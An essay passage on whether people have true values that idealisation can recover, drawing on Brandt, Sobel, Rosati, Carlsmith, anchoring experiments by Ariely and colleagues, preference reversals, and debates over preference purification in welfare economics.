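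Brandt and Lewis could agree about everything the donor feels after the film, but they would disagree about which of those feelings has authority. Giving her more information wouldn't settle that. She would have to choose between the two tests, which requires another normative assumption.

### How much one mind can take in

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be represented in many ways. The donor could watch the birds die one by one, read that they make up 2% of the population, or follow a single bird through its last hour. All three might be accurate and vivid, yet they could easily leave her wanting different things.

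A defender of Brandt could ask for the representation that conveys the most, but the film conveys more about suffering and the percentage more about the survival of the species, so the donor would have to know which matters more before she could choose between them. The defender could instead require that a desire survive every accurate representation. The donor's concern for suffering birds might well pass that test, but her figure of $50 probably wouldn't, and neither would any other exact sum.

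David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could take in everything these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self has to know what each is like for the person living it, and some experiences depend on not knowing other ways of life. A nun who has never left her convent may feel a contentment that nobody could feel after living as a film star. Sobel considered letting the informed self live each life in turn, forgetting the others each time, and then recover all the memories at once, but he saw little reason to trust her opinion after such a shock. She might even regard her ordinary life as most people would regard life with severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

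Rosati pointed out that what people learn from an experience depends on their character. A timid person and a reckless one would form different impressions of the same year at sea. The traits that help someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. If the informed self loses too many of the actual person's traits, that person has less reason to accept her as an authority.

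One reply is that because the donor isn't choosing between whole lives, she only needs to know about ponds, birds and her bank balance, which a single mind can hold. This preserves many everyday uses of the idea, but only by limiting the informed self to *relevant* facts, and Carlsmith asks what determines relevance. For example, whether it's relevant that a friend is asking depends on whether friendship should count.

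### Different routes to different selves

Carlsmith's larger worry is that different improvements could produce different values. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with a slot in its program where someone has written "maximize paperclips!" Engineers could make Clippy much cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed. They could also read the slot without imagining an ideal Clippy. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. If a person's values just are whatever the improvement produces, nobody can check whether the improvement has changed them.

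He describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his ideal self has read everything, that self may well be an egoist. The altruist could regard the novel as brainwashing or as offering a more compelling view of life than his own. He already knows he would say the latter after reading it, but that doesn't tell him whether to read it. The order of reading could matter too, since a book may affect someone differently if he has read its best critics first.

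A very well-informed self might also be unrecognisable. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines for reasons no human could follow. This "galaxy Joe" tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he isn't sure there is an answer.

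Someone therefore has to say which improvements count. Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so:

- A theory could prescribe the same improvements for everyone. But asking for more empathy, or for a cool hour and not a hot one, already expresses a value judgement.
- Each person could use the methods of reflection that she actually favours. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the birds, and her present opinions about reflection would be immune from criticism.
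- Each person could use the methods that her ideal self would favour. This is circular, and it is too easy to satisfy. Someone who had been an ordinary man until a brainwasher made him care only about paperclips might be grateful for the treatment.

Carlsmith also asks, "What counts as an evaluative bias, if there is no independent evaluative truth?" If the donor has to remove her biases to construct an ideal self, she can't use that self to learn which of her concerns are biases.

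Idealisers can hope that people would end up with similar values whatever order they read their books in, but nobody has shown this. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that a person improve in small steps, with each version approving the next, and Carlsmith finds this approach reasonable. The commenter expects it to help while the remaining faults are obvious and to become less useful afterwards.

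Ideal selves who disagree on some things can still agree on others. Carlsmith is confident that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake without knowing which ideal self is right. Similarly, every informed version of the donor might care whether birds suffer, even if some would give $20 and others $500.

### Prices from a social security number

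Idealisation could also fail simply because the donor never had a true figure for the birds. In that case, there was nothing for a bias to distort or for her to recover by becoming better informed.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people have such figures for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products with an average shop price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. As in Armstrong's chocolate example, each student said whether he would pay his last two social security digits in dollars for each product, and then stated the most he would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, under rules that made honesty the best policy. This table gives the average maximum price, with the students divided into fifths by their digits:

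| Product | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth | Correlation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackball | $8.64 | $11.82 | $13.45 | $21.18 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $26.82 | $29.27 | $34.55 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $14.45 | $12.55 | $15.45 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $22.45 | $18.09 | $24.55 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $16.18 | $15.82 | $19.27 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
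| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $10.64 | $12.45 | $13.27 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Students with the highest digits offered 2 to 3.5 times as much as students with the lowest. Yet over 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which item in each pair they preferred, but not how much either was worth to them.

A correlation of 0.52 means that the digits accounted for about 27% of the variation in what students would pay for the keyboard. For the book, the figure was only about 10%. The rest could include real differences in taste, along with other influences as arbitrary as the digits.

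The students may not have known much about trackballs, so Ariely and colleagues tested something people could sample first, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They split 132 people, mostly MIT students, into three groups. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another the same about 50 cents, and asked the third nothing. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound. The average was 60 cents in the 50-cent group, 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 44 cents in the group asked nothing. All three groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gaps between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

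In a third experiment, 90 students priced sounds ten times as long, after considering a dollar amount taken from the first three digits of their social security numbers. Those with numbers above the median wanted $5.76 on average, and the others wanted $3.55. The order of the sounds also mattered. Students who began with the shortest sound wanted $5.56 for the middle one, while those who began with the longest wanted $3.65 for it. Apparently each student adjusted up or down from a rather arbitrary first price.

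Afterwards, the students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that milk had gone off. Their digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students knew how unpleasant the sound was compared with other bad experiences, but they seem to have had trouble turning this into dollars.

Three further experiments tested the limits of the effect:

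- In the fourth, 53 students competed in auctions to hear the sound for money. Bids within each auction grew more alike, but those who had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents a sound, and those who had first considered 10 cents earned 8 cents.
- In the fifth, 44 students considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, each with a different sound. The first sum had the most lasting effect. By the third sound, students who had begun with 90 cents wanted 63 cents, and those who had begun with 10 cents wanted 45.
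- In the sixth, 59 people in Berkeley chose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade, with no prices involved. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink. Those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162.

Ariely and colleagues call the overall pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. They suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, that something irrelevant can decide where in this range her first answer falls, and that she then keeps her later answers consistent with it. Someone who saw only the later answers would think she had known all along which prices she would accept.

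Even the ordering isn't always secure. Ariely and colleagues report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes can't say whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In one study, students who had first considered paying to hear a poetry reading were willing to pay, while students who had first considered being paid to hear it wanted money. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings, so the first group treated a longer reading as better and the second treated it as worse.

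### Whether the prices are really arbitrary

Later attempts to replicate the pricing results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects on the prices of common goods. A blog post about their work, *Replicating anchoring effects*, adds that they found no effect on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported failing to replicate one of the original experiments, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A small study can miss an effect without being strong evidence against it. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) notes that anchoring replicates strongly when people estimate facts but inconsistently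 when they price products.

The effect on prices is therefore probably real in some conditions, but we can't assume it is usually as large as it was for the keyboards. If it is often small, people's valuations are less arbitrary than the original table suggests.

Other evidence for arbitrary valuations doesn't depend on anchoring. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other about a one-in-three chance of winning $16 and a two-in-three chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. They seemed to focus mainly on the chance of winning when they chose, and on the amount they could win when they named a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

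The reversals support the view that people construct their preferences while answering, since a stored ranking should have produced the same order under both questions. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a collection, *The Construction of Preference*, which includes the anchoring paper. The donor shows a similar pattern, since she would choose to rescue the larger flock but would pay the same amount to rescue either one.

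Itamar Simonson replied in 2008 that people also have *inherent* preferences, which can lie dormant until they experience the thing itself. The question in his title is "Will I like a 'medium' pillow?" A shopper who has never thought about pillows will have to make up an answer, and the label's wording may affect it. But she may already be disposed to sleep badly on a soft pillow, and she will know after a few nights on one. Experiments on constructed preferences tend to study the answer given in the shop, before such a disposition has had a chance to appear.

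Simonson's point limits what the experiments can show, but it doesn't fully explain their results. People in the noise experiments had already heard the sound, and hearing it again didn't remove the influence of the first sum of money they had considered. The disposition Simonson describes showed up in how they ranked the annoyances, but it was apparently too vague to determine a price.

The donor may have a similar disposition about birds. She can tell that their suffering matters to her more than a second pair of boots, but perhaps nothing in her corresponds to $50 rather than $30 or $80. But the experiments make her indifference to the number of birds harder to explain away. Ariely and colleagues note that people neglect quantity most when they see only one quantity, and respond much more when they see several. In one study of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna, the difference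 in price between a large and a small amount was 2.5 times as great when the same person priced both. The donor considered both flocks and still said $50, so the difficulty of judging a number on its own doesn't easily explain her answer.

### The rational agent inside

Economists who want to respect people's own judgements face the same difficulty. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many try to work out what she would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treat that as her real preference. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. In one experiment they cite, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. As with the donor's offers of $50 and $20 for the same covers, the difference doesn't show which price was wrong.

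Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives little support to this picture. Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, which may sound like the inner agent. But the slow system evolved later and may mainly help when the fast one runs into difficulty. There is no particular reason to expect the slow system to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

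Their main argument is about Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever a cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of published information. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose this knowledge doesn't determine which is better for him. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. So someone could have every improvement that Sunstein and Thaler ask for and still choose according to how the food is displayed.

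If a defender of purification insisted that a rational person must have a ranking that doesn't depend on the layout, SuperReasoner could invent one. But the cafeteria couldn't use a newly invented ranking as evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante and colleagues criticise, questions their claim that purified preferences lack a psychological basis and distinguishes his own view from that of the behavioural economists. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, also defends the method, arguing that it needs no hidden reasoner because an economist can ask which preferences would make a person's existing attitudes consistent without supposing that any part of her has already worked this out. Bernheim and Rangel's method instead avoids the problem by leaving a range of values where a person's choices conflict.

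These replies avoid assuming a little person inside the shell, but they don't resolve the cafeteria case, because Joe could make his attitudes consistent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement among economists to a choice of axiom. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context, and others assume that the person's own preferences decide what is good for them. If Joe's considered preference really does depend on how the counter is arranged, an economist can't hold both assumptions.

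Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell the same supply at different prices, a customer who accidentally picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake by almost anyone's standard. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, whereas cake and fruit have no such ranking. The donor would make the same kind of mistake if she paid one contractor $50 for covers that another would fit for $40.

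### Discovering, accepting a range, or deciding

If there is a fact about everything the donor values, she should keep investigating. She should vary the film, the wording and the order of the arguments, and treat her current opinion as an estimate. This advice follows from Greenberg's view that values are facts about the brain, and from the hope that all routes to an ideal self converge. It is good advice wherever a factual mistake might be involved, as it was for Alfred. But she may spend years refining a figure when there is no correct one.

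If there is a fact only about *some* of what she values, she should look for whatever stays the same under every reasonable way of asking. Perhaps she always cares that the birds suffer and always prefers to rescue the larger flock. She can regard those concerns as hers with some confidence. If her figure moves between $30 and $80 depending on how the question begins, she can give any sum in that range without worrying that another would have been truer to her. The pricing experiments fit this view best, since people were mostly consistent about which of two similar goods was better but not about what either was worth. But a concern that stays the same could still be a bias she absorbed from the charity appeals.

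Carlsmith leans towards a third view, which he admits he hasn't fully worked out. He thinks that people partly create their values by choosing what to stand by, and that an ideal self is only an adviser whom they may ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every route led to it. On this view, the donor should learn what she can about the birds and herself, and then decide whether to be someone who counts every bird or someone who gives her share, because no further discovery will settle the question.

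The difficulty with this view is that it seems to make her decision impossible to get wrong. A woman brought up to think her ambitions selfish could decide to stand by self-sacrifice, and the view gives no grounds for calling that a mistake. Carlsmith accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, but argues that the person cares about the result, unlike someone picking between two identical tins of soup.

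In the anchoring experiments, the students also stood by their first answers, and they built a consistent set of prices on a number the government had assigned to them, without realizing that they were deciding anything. So even if the matter is up to the donor, she should find out what she can about where the $50 came from before she commits to it.
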